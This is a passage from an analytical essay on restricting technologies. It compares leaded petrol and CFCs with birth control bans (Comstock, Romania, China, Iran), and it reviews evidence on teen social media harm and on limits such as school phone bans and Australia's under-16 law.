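Another gap is in the treaty itself, which exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use to make other chemicals. Governments allowed this because they assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that continuing industrial emissions are slowing the recovery. Together with debris from spacecraft, these emissions could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

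In 2016 members extended the treaty by agreeing to cut HFCs, which replaced many of the older chemicals. HFCs do not damage ozone, but they do warm the climate. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Funding may become a problem, however. In November 2026 members agreed to give the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). That is 28% less than the record $965 million for the previous three years.

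### The hole and the substitutes

Satellite maps of the ozone hole gave people a simple picture of the damage. But the first aerosol bans came years before anyone discovered the hole, when the harm was still a hypothesis, so the hole cannot explain all the early action. Spray manufacturers could switch to other gases or to pumps at little cost.

The negotiators in Montreal also largely set the ozone hole aside, because scientists had not yet settled its cause. Research flights through it were still under way in September 1987, and the clearest evidence against CFCs came out after governments had adopted the treaty. The hole may have alarmed voters and ministers before then. Its effect is easier to see after the treaty, when DuPont promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs and governments replaced the treaty's 50% cut with a full phase-out.

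Substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals in fridges were not ready at first. DuPont had cut back its research around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them. The prospect of a strict limit created that market. Because the ozone hole led to a stricter limit, it also helped bring about the substitutes.

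Cheap substitutes seem to have been more necessary than the discovery of the ozone hole. Several countries banned CFC sprays before scientists discovered the hole, but governments would have found it much harder to ban CFCs in refrigeration without a substitute. Substitutes were not enough by themselves, since refiners could make unleaded petrol long before most governments required it. The discovery of the hole probably brought the end of CFCs forward by some years.

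### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Giving up guns, unlike giving up CFCs, might have exposed a country to attack, so people who think societies can control technology often cite Japan. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, described how the Japanese took up European firearms after 1543, used them in large battles and then returned to the sword for more than 200 years. Even a reviewer in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine doubted that this proved technology can be controlled, because Japan was then a closed feudal society at peace (*a giant step back*, 1979).

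Japanese historians reject the story that Japan gave up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarises their findings from local archives. Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In 1745 the 955 households of one mountain district had 436 guns for hunting, and by 1836 the district had 586. In the Matsumoto domain, villagers had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the warriors had 200. The "sword hunt" of 1588 was mainly meant to distinguish warriors from everyone else by controlling who could carry swords.

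Japan's Tokugawa government restricted how people used guns. In 1610 it forbade villagers to use them in disputes over land or water, and threatened to wipe out villages that disobeyed. Villages registered guns and checked who could be trusted with them. One man asked to keep his for another year, but his village judged him selfish and gave it to somebody else. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that they would not shoot at each other, and protesters fired guns mainly as signals. Howell (2009) argues in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* that for much of the Tokugawa period people regarded guns as farm tools for protecting crops.

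Kevin Kelly and Matthijs Maas both count Japan as a case of restraint, but it never had the long gun ban they describe. The story still circulates, for example in thecis.ca's *Resistance is futile, or is it?* (2025). The real history is a better precedent for phones, because villagers kept guns as a useful tool and accepted limits on their use. Villagers had some say in those limits, although unelected rulers backed the limits with threats.

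Japan fell behind in gun design. For two centuries its rulers restricted foreign contact and faced no serious threat from abroad, so they had little to gain from better weapons. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate and the regional lords hurried to buy modern rifles and cannon. John von Neumann's objection that whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage had not applied while Japan had no rivals. Once rivals arrived, Japan abandoned its restraint.

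### What made worldwide restriction possible

The features below made leaded petrol and CFCs easier to restrict. Phones and social media have some of them, and contraceptives have fewer.

| Feature | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Phones and social media | Contraceptives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users have no wish for the part that does harm | Yes | Yes | Often not | No |
| A substitute does the same job at a similar cost | Yes | Yes, eventually | Rarely | No |
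| A few companies supply most of it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Physical measurements can settle whether it does harm | Yes, after decades | Yes | Only in part | No |
| Breaking the limit brings little advantage over rival countries | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |

The main difficulty with phones is the lack of a substitute. An app that stops after twenty minutes does not do the same job as one that keeps a bored teenager watching. The harm is also harder to measure, because a blood test can detect lead but no test can show how much of a teenager's unhappiness came from her phone.

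A government that restricted contraceptives because it was worried about falling birth rates would be trying to prevent the result that users want. No substitute could satisfy both the government and the users. Scientists also cannot settle whether a smaller family is a harm, although they can count births.

Countries may not need a worldwide agreement to control either technology. Lost sleep and low birth rates, like lead from exhaust, mostly affect people in the country where they occur. A government can therefore gain from a limit that its neighbours reject, provided it can enforce the limit against foreign apps or smuggled pills.

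## Birth control and the difficulty of restricting what users endorse

Most smokers wish they had never started, but few women seem to feel that way about the contraceptive pill. American regulators approved the first one in 1960. About 1.2 million American women took the pill daily by 1962, and 6.5 million did by 1964, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Birth Control Pill*. Women who take the pill usually endorse their use of it, because they want its main effect, which is to prevent pregnancy.

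The alleged harm falls mostly on other people. Without immigration, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. At 1.4, each generation is about a third smaller than the one before, so fewer workers support more pensioners. A couple who stop at one child bear almost none of this harm. A government may therefore see a reason to limit birth control even if every user is content with it, and several have tried to do so.

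### Careers, marriage and family size

The pill reduced the risk that pregnancy would interrupt a woman's long professional training. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) reports that 3% of women using the pill typically become pregnant in a year, compared with 12% of those using condoms and 20% of those using a diaphragm. If the risk stays the same each year, a student's chance of becoming pregnant during a four-year medical degree is 11% with the pill, 40% with condoms and 59% with a diaphragm.

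Unmarried students got the pill several years after married women did. Until the late 1960s, no state allowed a doctor to prescribe it to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent, and in most states women were minors until 21. Some students told doctors they were engaged. Then states lowered the age of majority and gave teenagers more rights, partly because of the Vietnam War. Because states did this in different years and for reasons that had little to do with contraception, Goldin and Katz could compare women of the same age in states that had and had not changed their laws.

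Among women with college degrees, 47% of those born in the 1940s married before age 23, compared with 38% of those born in the early 1950s. Goldin and Katz estimate that easier access to the pill accounts for 24% to 37% of this fall. They also credit the pill with most of the rise between 1970 and 1990 in the share of women graduates working as doctors or lawyers. But for careers they compared generations rather than states, which makes it harder to rule out other causes, such as new laws against sex discrimination.

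Abortion became legal in the same years, so its effects are difficult to separate from the pill's. Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, reexamined the state laws and concluded that the pill changed young women's sexual behaviour, but that access to abortion, rather than the pill, let many of them delay marriage and motherhood. An earlier version, *Power of the Pill or Power of Abortion?* (2012), found delays both where states legalised abortion and where they let young unmarried women consent to it themselves. Goldin and Katz had accounted for abortion, but in one of their tests the pill's effect on marriage halved and could have been due to chance. The pill's share of the change is therefore uncertain, but it is much clearer that women married later once they could control when they had children.

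The pill may have made some women worse off even though they didn't take it. Goldin and Katz explain this with a model of the marriage market. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that waiting to marry lowers a couple's welfare by 6 without the pill and by 3 with it. A woman whose career would add 8 to a household waits in both cases, and the pill raises her value as a match by 3. If her career would add 5, she waits only with the pill, and her value rises by 2. If it would add 1, she marries early in both cases and her value stays the same. Because other women have become more attractive matches, she may end up with a less desirable husband. Students who were not on TikTok similarly wanted others to leave it. But a woman's interest in keeping the pill away from her rivals is a poor reason to ban it.

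Women also came to want fewer children. In 1963, 80% of non-Catholic women at American colleges wanted three or more children. Ten years later only 29% of college women did, and almost 10% wanted none. The two surveys covered slightly different groups, and feminism and better jobs could explain much of the shift. But the pill could have contributed even among students who had not yet taken it. IWPR's *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*, a review by an American research institute, argues that a young woman plans her education and career differently if she knows she will be able to decide when to have a child.

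### The Comstock laws

In 1873, when almost no American woman could vote, Congress passed the Comstock Act, which classed contraceptives as obscene and banned mailing or importing them. Bailey (2009), in *Momma's Got the Pill*, counts 47 states with obscenity laws, 24 of which banned the sale of contraceptives. Seven of those 24 made an exception for doctors. Connecticut also banned their use, and a married couple could be jailed for 60 days for it, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The 150-Year Battle Over Birth Control* (2023).

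Before the pill, these bans had very little effect. In 1955 married women in states with sales bans used contraception about as often as women elsewhere. Petrol stations sold condoms, and mail-order firms sold diaphragms as "feminine hygiene" products. The pill happened to make the bans easier to enforce, because women needed a prescription from a doctor and a refill from a pharmacist, both of whom could lose their licences. By 1965 women in states that banned sales with no exception for doctors were 25% to 30% less likely to have used the pill than women in other states of the same region.

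The bans also affected births. Between 1957 and 1965, the birth rate in these states rose by about 8 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 relative to their neighbours'. Bailey calculates that this meant about 125,000 extra births in 1965. After the Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban that year, the gap in pill use closed within about two years and the gap in births narrowed. The gap in pill use closed too soon after the ruling to be explained by more conservative attitudes in these states.

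Bailey then estimates that the pill explains about 40% of the national decline in births. The rate fell from 163 births per 1,000 married women in 1956 to 131 in 1966. If contraception had kept failing as often as it did in 1955, the rate would still have fallen to 144, because fewer couples were trying to have a child. The remaining drop of 13 came from fewer failures, which she attributes to the pill. The economist Gary Becker thought the pill was probably not a major cause, and births had also dropped sharply in the 1920s without it. Bailey agrees that women had other reasons to want fewer children, and the pill made it easier to act on them.

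The Comstock laws lasted long after most Americans had stopped supporting them. In a 1959 Gallup poll, 73% thought birth control information should be available to anyone who wanted it. A state court had upheld Connecticut's birth control ban in 1940, but police rarely enforced it, so few people had a pressing reason to campaign for repeal. In 1961 Estelle Griswold of Planned Parenthood and Lee Buxton, a Yale doctor, opened a birth control clinic there to challenge the law. Police raided it after nine days. In the resulting case, the Supreme Court ruled that the ban violated a married couple's right to privacy, and in 1972 it struck down a Massachusetts ban on sales to unmarried people. The court held that a majority had no right to make this choice for a couple, which took the question out of collective control.

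### The encyclical of 1968

When the Catholic Church tried to limit use of the pill, it had no single point at which it could block access. John Rock, a Catholic doctor who had helped test the pill, argued that it only adjusted a woman's natural cycle. Most members of a Vatican commission favoured relaxing the rules. In July 1968 Pope Paul VI rejected their advice and told Catholics not to use the pill or any other artificial method of birth control.

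The church kept its rule on birth control, but many American Catholics were already breaking it. National surveys found that about half of married Catholic women had used a forbidden method by 1965, and about two thirds by 1970. A priest could learn of it only if a woman told him, whereas an Amish minister can see a car in a farmyard. Many Catholics stopped mentioning the subject at confession. Italy and Poland, where most people are Catholic, now have some of the lowest birth rates in Europe.

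### Romania's Decree 770

Romania's communist government used far more force. In 1965 the country had four abortions for every live birth, because abortion was legal and modern contraceptives were scarce. The dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, worried about falling births, banned most abortions without warning in October 1966. He made exceptions for women over 42, women who already had four children, and cases of rape, incest or medical need. His government also stopped importing contraceptives.

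Pop-Eleches (2009) reports in *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education and Fertility* that the fertility rate jumped from 1.9 children per woman in 1966 to 3.7 in 1967. This rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived her whole life under one year's birth rates. It fell over the next few years as people found ways around the ban, then stayed above the average of nearby countries until 1989.

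Illegal abortion was one of those ways. Romania's maternal death rate was similar to its neighbours' in 1966, but by the late 1980s it was ten times that of any other European country. Unsafe abortions killed about 10,000 women, by the usual estimate. Many Romanian women risked their lives to avoid another child, whereas Norwegian gamblers mostly stopped playing when the slot machines disappeared. The government lifted the ban within days of Ceaușescu's fall in December 1989, and the maternal death rate roughly halved in a year.

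The 1967 jump in births exaggerates how many more children women had in the end. A woman who had an unplanned baby at 23 could still end up with the two children she wanted by having only one more. Marginal Revolution's *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* (2026) quotes the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who compared how many children women in Romania and Bulgaria had over their lifetimes. They found no large and lasting rise in Romania.

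The demographer Lyman Stone, who wants higher birth rates, disputes this in *Coercive Pronatalism Worked And Was Evil* (2026), which compares Romania with the average of several neighbours. The generations of Romanian women who spent most of their fertile years under the decree had more children than women in any of those countries. Pop-Eleches compares Romania with Hungary and estimates an increase of about half a child per woman, or 25%. These comparisons are more convincing than one with Bulgaria alone. Even so, that is a small increase for 23 years of police checks for pregnancy, and Romanians surveyed in 1975 wanted only 2.22 children on average.

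Stone thinks that money also contributed, because the government raised child benefits and taxed childless people more. Fifth births rose by 53% between 1966 and 1970, even though women with four children could still have a legal abortion, but contraceptives had become scarcer for those women too. When the ban ended, births fell by 30% almost immediately while the main benefits stayed in place, which suggests that coercion mattered more. Pop-Eleches also compared this fall with the trend in Moldova, which had a similar population and an even worse economic collapse but no change in its abortion law.

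The ban hit women with little schooling hardest. After its repeal, their fertility rate fell from 3.22 to 2.10, compared with 1.41 to 1.02 among university graduates. Better-off women had presumably found it easier to avoid pregnancy under the ban. *The impact of an abortion ban on socioeconomic outcomes of children* (2006), also by Pop-Eleches, found that children born because of the decree did worse at school and later at work than children from similar families. On average, they still did better at school than earlier children, because educated city women had been the most likely to have abortions and now had more babies.

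### China and Iran today

China spent more than three decades punishing couples for having too many children, and now wants them to have more. On 1 January 2026 it began charging 13% value-added tax on condoms and contraceptive drugs, which had been free of the tax since 1993, and exempted childcare and matchmaking services. If shops pass on the whole tax, a 50-yuan packet of condoms costs 6.5 yuan more. Raising a child costs several hundred thousand yuan, so the tax gives hardly anyone a reason to have one. It could cause some unplanned pregnancies among people with little money.

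Nobody can yet measure the tax's effect on births. A baby conceived when the tax began would have been due in the autumn of 2026, and China usually publishes each year's births the following January. Births were already falling before the tax, from 9.54 million in 2024 to 7.92 million in 2025.

Iran went further in 2021, when a law ended free contraceptives in public clinics and banned most sterilisation. The government had begun offering free contraceptives and sterilisation in 1989, and fertility fell from more than six children per woman in the early 1980s to about two by 2000. After the 2021 law, births continued to fall, from about 1.1 million in the year to March 2022 to about 980,000 in the year to March 2025. They might have fallen further without the law, because the large generation born in the 1980s was reaching the end of its fertile years. Women who can afford contraceptives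 still buy them from pharmacies, so the law mainly affects those who relied on the clinics.

### Hanson's account of cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks birth control is a minor cause of falling births. In Ivan's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says he began by asking why births were falling and found about half a dozen cultural trends, all lowering births. He then asked why so many norms would go wrong at once. His answer was cultural drift, in which failure no longer corrects bad norms.

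Hanson argues that humans have outdone other animals mainly by copying one another. Useful habits spread, and groups with harmful ones shrink or get absorbed. People can vary some habits alone, such as how they run a shop, so good ideas about shops spread quickly. But a society shares its norms about marriage, work and family, and punishes people who depart from them. Hanson thinks these norms improve mainly when whole cultures compete and some lose. He compares this to business, where he says most innovation comes from good firms replacing bad ones rather than from firms reforming themselves.

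Competition between cultures keeps norms useful only if there are many cultures, bad norms seriously harm the cultures that hold them, and neither the norms nor the cultures' surroundings change too fast. Hanson says the world met these conditions in 1700. It had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them conservative and close to starvation, and its economy took about a thousand years to double. Since then, nations have absorbed the villages, and educated elites everywhere have come to share much the same values. Rich societies hardly ever collapse, the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he points out that people hesitate to rebuild a telephone system because so much depends on it, yet readily change their deepest values.

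He concludes that norms are now drifting in harmful directions, with low fertility as the main symptom. In economic models where new ideas come from people, innovation slows to a halt as the population shrinks. He expects innovation to halt in 50 to 100 years, unless cheap human-level AI arrives first to replace the missing people. After that, religious groups that keep apart from wider society and have many children, such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox, would gradually take over.

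The prediction about innovation is the easiest part to doubt. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by Hanson's interviewer, notes that Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson relies on, says his results are not a forecast. The anthropologist Robert Boyd argues that modern science depends more on its institutions than on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd seems not to know the relevant economics. The essay also argues that anyone who values free inquiry or equality between the sexes has a reason to worry about a future dominated by the Amish.

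Hanson's account of the cause is also hard to test. Drift by itself could take norms in any direction, yet births have fallen in nearly every country as it grew richer. Births in Iran fell fastest under a clerical government that was trying to keep Western culture out, which counts against the reply Hanson could make, that all countries followed a single world culture as it drifted. Better schooling for girls, fewer child deaths and free contraception explain Iran's fall more simply. Moreover, a norm is well adapted in Hanson's sense if the group that holds it survives and grows, whether or not its members live well, so a norm that gave every woman eight children and no schooling could qualify.

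### Other causes, including smartphones

Fertility fell long before modern contraception. French couples were having fewer children by the late eighteenth century. White American women had about seven children each in 1800 but only a little more than two in the 1930s, when the Comstock laws were still in force. Japan's fertility rate was already 1.34 when it approved the low-dose pill in 1999. Couples limited births by using withdrawal, condoms and abortion, and by marrying later. A ban on the pill alone would therefore not restore large families.

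More recently, smartphones may also have lowered birth rates, perhaps because young people who spend their evenings online meet fewer partners. Births fell in many rich countries after about 2010, as phones spread. But phones reached most places at nearly the same time, soon after a financial crisis and while housing was becoming more expensive, so the timing alone is weak evidence that phones caused the decline.

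Home broadband is easier to study because it arrived in different places in different years. The economists Melanie Guldi and Chris Herbst estimated that broadband explained at least 7% of the fall in American teenage births between 1999 and 2007. In Germany, by contrast, Francesco Billari and colleagues found that fast internet raised births among educated women over 25, apparently because it let them work from home. Neither study covered a time when most people carried a phone everywhere, and the smartphone's effect remains much less certain than the pill's.

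Whether low fertility is harmful depends partly on what people want. Fewer births strain pensions, but they also reduce pollution and leave parents more time and money for each child. Yet people in many rich countries say they would like more children than they have. Goldin and Katz note that neither the students of 1963 nor those of 1973 had as many children as they had wanted. A woman can therefore endorse the pill and still regret having only one child. Taking away her contraceptives would not give her the partner, flat or job security she was waiting for. Helping her get these would serve both her wishes and the government's.

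Rulers imposed both bans without consulting the women who had to live with them, so neither was an example of collective control. No Romanian voted on Decree 770, and women had no vote on the pope's decision.

### Wishes held before and after

If a technology changes what people want, somebody has to decide whose wishes count, even if the vote on it is fair. An American student in 1963 who wanted four children might have opposed a technology that would lead students to want two, but a student in 1973 who wanted two would have seen nothing to regret.

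One possibility is to go by the wishes people had before they used the technology. This gives a sensible result for heroin, because hardly anyone who has never taken it wants to become dependent on it. The result for the pill is mixed. Women in 1960 wanted to choose when to have children, but many of them might have rejected the later marriages and smaller families that followed. Their wishes had also adapted to their circumstances. When only about 4% of law students were women, a girl had little reason to hope for a legal career. Letting those wishes decide would have imposed limits on her daughters that she never chose herself.

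If we judge a technology by what its users want after using it, the pill clearly passes. Heroin often fails because many users want to stop, much like people who struggle to control their phone use. But a drug that also removed the wish to stop would pass, because all its users would approve of it, however much they had neglected their children and their health. The more completely a product controlled its users' judgement, the better it would do on this test.

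Requiring approval both before and after would exclude the imaginary drug, but also compulsory schooling for children who hated the idea at six and were grateful at thirty. It might also exclude the pill, if voters in 1960 had foreseen and disliked its effects on family life.

A better test is how the wishes changed. The pill gave women a choice they had lacked, and many then found that they wanted different things. They could still change their minds, because most women who stop taking it can conceive again within months. Heroin makes it harder for a user to act on her own judgement, and she suffers withdrawal if she tries to stop. The pill passes this test, while heroin and the imaginary drug fail. The test gives a less clear result for effects on a whole society. A woman who stops taking the pill cannot bring back the marriage market of 1960, and one who postponed children until she was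 42 may no longer be able to conceive.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill suggested that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have known both. For heroin, these would be former rather than current users, and for the pill, women who had lived as adults without it and then with it. A woman who was 25 when the pill went on sale is now over 90, so very few are left. There is less time to consult such judges about phones, because in many countries a sixteen-year-old has never known a school where the older pupils did not have them.

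## The restrictions on screens and social media now being tried

Hardly any teenager today knows what growing up without a phone is like, so researchers compare generations. In an annual American government survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who reported a major depressive episode rose from about 12% in 2010 to about 23% in 2019. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt based *The Anxious Generation* (2024) on figures like these.

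Haidt argues that between about 2010 and 2015, smartphones replaced a childhood of play with one spent largely on screens. He says teenagers lost sleep, attention and time with friends as a result, and that girls were hurt most because they used social media more. He recommends no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools and more unsupervised play. He also describes a collective trap in which parents give in because other parents have.

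### The dispute over harm

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* and wrote that the science does not support its main claim. She said hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found none, or small and mixed ones. If heavy users are unhappier, the unhappiness may have come before the heavy use. She thinks violence, discrimination and economic hardship are among the better explanations.

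Doctors also began screening more for depression. The economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie found that in New Jersey, much of the rise in young people's hospital visits for suicidal thoughts came from new screening and changes in how hospitals recorded the visits. But suicides among American teenagers also rose, which more screening would not cause.

The two sides read the same surveys differently. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed answers from more than 350,000 British and American teenagers and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge objected that this average combines boys with girls and television with social media. For girls' social media use alone, they put the correlation at 0.15 to 0.2, which would account for about 2% to 4% of the variation. Neither figure shows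 whether technology use lowers wellbeing or low wellbeing leads teenagers to use more technology.

Experiments can show this, although most have recruited adults. In the largest, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 Americans to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for either one week or six before the 2020 election. Compared with the one-week break, the six-week break improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. Women under 25 who left Instagram gained more, about 0.11.

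By a rough calculation, if 10% of people are depressed enough to need help, worsening everyone's mood by 0.06 standard deviations raises the share to about 11%. Among American girls, the share rose from 12% to 23%. That would require mood to worsen by about 0.44 standard deviations, four times the effect of leaving Instagram on young women. If the experiments measure the whole effect, social media explains only part of the rise.

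Reviews that combine many experiments also find little effect. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, averaged the results of 27 experiments in 2024 and got an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that many of these experiments lasted a week or less, and that people may still be missing their apps at that point. A 2025 review by Laura Lemahieu and colleagues covered ten experiments on complete breaks from social media, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant change in mood or life satisfaction. Ferguson still sees a "large gap" between public perception and the evidence, according to Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026).

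Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports research suggesting that the age at which children start, along with parents and schools, may matter as much to teenagers' mental health as restricting access to platforms. But parents who make a child wait may also handle bedtimes, homework and friendships differently, so the age itself may not be the cause.

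### What experiments on individuals miss

The experiments above took individuals off a platform while nearly everyone they knew stayed on it. In the earlier example of the collective trap, a pupil on the platform loses 5 when everyone uses it. If a researcher pays her to leave while the others stay, she loses 10, so the experiment suggests that the platform makes her better off by 5. But if everyone left, she would lose nothing, so the platform actually makes her worse off by 5.

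Real experiments could go wrong in the same way. If children have stopped going to the park after school because of their phones, a girl who puts hers away for six weeks still has nobody to meet there.

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) could compare whole student communities that already had it with those that did not. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, a little more than the deactivation experiments found but far less than the generational change. The students were adults using an early version of Facebook on computers.

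Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski (2023) compared 72 countries from 2008 to 2019 and found no sign that wellbeing fell as more people joined Facebook. National averages could hide harm to teenage girls. Still, the claim that experiments miss a large shared effect needs its own evidence, and so far there is little.

Orben and colleagues have designed a trial in Bradford, England. They planned to recruit about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 and randomly assign whole year groups, so that classmates would face the same one-hour daily limit and night-time curfew.

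Social media probably harms some teenagers, but the average effect of staying off it is small. Governments therefore have much weaker evidence of harm than they had for lead or cigarettes, and they have had to decide on limits before researchers settle the question.

### Gaming limits in South Korea and China

South Korea tried a night-time limit before most of its teenagers had smartphones. From November 2011, game companies had to block anyone under 16 from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Companies could check a player's age because South Koreans registered for games with a national identity number. The law exempted most phone games.

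South Korea's online game shutdown law had little effect. Using national surveys of teenagers from 2011 to 2015, Jiyun Choi and colleagues (2018) found a brief fall in internet use but no lasting change in use, addiction or sleep. In another evaluation, the estimated gain in sleep was about a minute and a half a night. Children could get around the law by using a parent's identity number or playing on a phone instead.

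The law ended partly by accident. In 2021 Microsoft moved players of *Minecraft*, a building game popular with children, to a new type of account. In South Korea these accounts were open only to adults, because Microsoft had not built a separate system for the curfew. Complaints about the change helped persuade the government to drop the law, and parliament repealed it that November. Families can still ask companies to set playing hours for a child.

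China went much further. In November 2019 it limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on ordinary days and three hours on holidays, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since September 2021, they have been allowed to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Companies must check players' real names against a state system, and some also scan faces.

David Zendle and colleagues (2023) used records of more than seven billion hours of play, supplied by the games technology company Unity, to test the effect of the 2019 limits. They looked for accounts used for more than four hours a day on at least six days a week. After the limits began, an account was 1.14 times as likely to be used this heavily in a given week. The researchers considered the increase too small to matter and found no sign of a reduction. A check on the 2021 rules gave the same result.

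Their data could not separate children from adults. If children held only a small share of the accounts, a real fall in their play might not show in the total. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for just 0.4% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2022, and that the hours they played had fallen 92% from a year earlier. But Tencent counted only the accounts it had identified as belonging to minors, so it counted a boy playing on his grandmother's account as an adult.

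The two results are compatible. China almost certainly reduced play on children's own accounts, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of that play moved to adults' accounts.

### Phone bans in schools

Schools can enforce a rule more easily than game companies can, because a teacher can see a phone and take it away. A school ban also applies to all of a pupil's classmates at once, so it comes closer to a collective limit than the deactivation experiments do. However, the best studies have conflicting results on how bans affect marks.

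- **England:** Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy (2016) compared results at 91 schools before and after they banned phones. Marks rose by about 0.06 standard deviations on average and by about 0.14 among the weakest pupils. The strongest pupils did not change.
- **Sweden:** Dany Kessel and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis and found no effect on marks.
- **Norway:** Sara Abrahamsson (2024) found that girls' marks rose by about 0.08 standard deviations, bullying fell, and girls made about 60% fewer visits to specialists for psychological symptoms.
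- **Florida:** David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) found slightly better test scores in the second year of a ban. In the first year suspensions rose, especially among Black pupils.
- **India:** Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 college students. Collecting phones before class raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile.

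The Indian result is the most reliable, because the classes that gave up their phones were chosen at random, but the students were adults. The fall in specialist visits in Norway is surprisingly large for a rule that covers a few hours a day, and the finding needs to be replicated elsewhere. Overall, bans seem to help weaker students a little.

School bans do not seem to reduce total screen time much. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools, 20 of which restricted phones. Pupils at the restrictive schools used their phones for about 40 minutes less during the school day. But the researchers found no clear difference in total use on weekdays or at weekends, or in mental wellbeing. They compared the schools at only one point in time, so the restrictive schools may have had different pupils to begin with.

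The students in the Indian trial became more supportive of restrictions after living under one. A ban is easier to keep if people come to like it, and a school can find out within a term whether they have.

### Australia's minimum age of 16

Australia's national limit on social media began in South Australia. The state's premier, Peter Malinauskas, acted at the urging of his wife, Annabel West, who had been reading Haidt's book, according to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*. The federal government quickly took up the idea, and parliament passed a national law in November 2024 with support from both main parties.

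Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube, according to *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by eSafety, the national online safety regulator. Children and parents face no penalty, and children may still watch videos on these platforms without logging in. Gaming platforms are exempt, but Orange City Life's *Kids at risk of grooming unless companies crack down* reports that since March 2026 they have had to check ages before showing players dangerous content.

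eSafety told platforms that asking users for their date of birth was not enough. A platform can estimate age from how somebody uses an account, from a selfie or from an identity document, but the law forbids it to make a government document the only option.

Age estimates from faces are least reliable near the age limit. If a system's estimates were spread around a person's true age with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, it would classify about 2% of children who had just turned 13 as 16 or older, but 37% of those aged fifteen and a half. It would also wrongly turn away a quarter of 17-year-olds. A platform could ask for documents in doubtful cases, but many 15-year-olds and some adults don't have any readily available.

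The government raised the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$109.2 million, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. In March 2026 the regulator began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said in October that she expected to take all five to court.

### The first results

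Social Media Today reports that platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts and stopped more than 310,000 children from opening new ones. The 4.7 million accounts amount to more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15. Many children have several accounts, so the number removed is a poor measure of how many children left.

eSafety surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, shortly before or around the start of the law and again in March and April 2026. These changes were all larger than chance would easily explain.

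| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who thought those without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
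| Parents who felt pressure to allow what others allowed | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's use, among children who used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About seven in ten children who had an account at the start still had one. Of all the children, 13% lost their last account, but most of these kept using a restricted platform without one. Only 3% both lost their accounts and had not used the platforms in the previous four weeks.

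Most of the remaining use was on YouTube, which 73.6% of children had watched. Far fewer had used TikTok (34.6%), Snapchat (27.9%) or Instagram (25.5%). A ten-year-old who watches football clips without logging in counts as a user, but she has no followers and gets no messages from strangers. The 81.5% figure therefore makes the law look less effective than it was. But use of each platform also fell only slightly, and only Snapchat's fall was statistically significant. About three in five children used social media daily, as before.

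Another study, published in the *British Medical Journal*, found even less change. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 people aged 12 to 17. Three months into the ban, more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*. The study found no significant effect on whether teenagers used social media or for how long, Internazionale reports.

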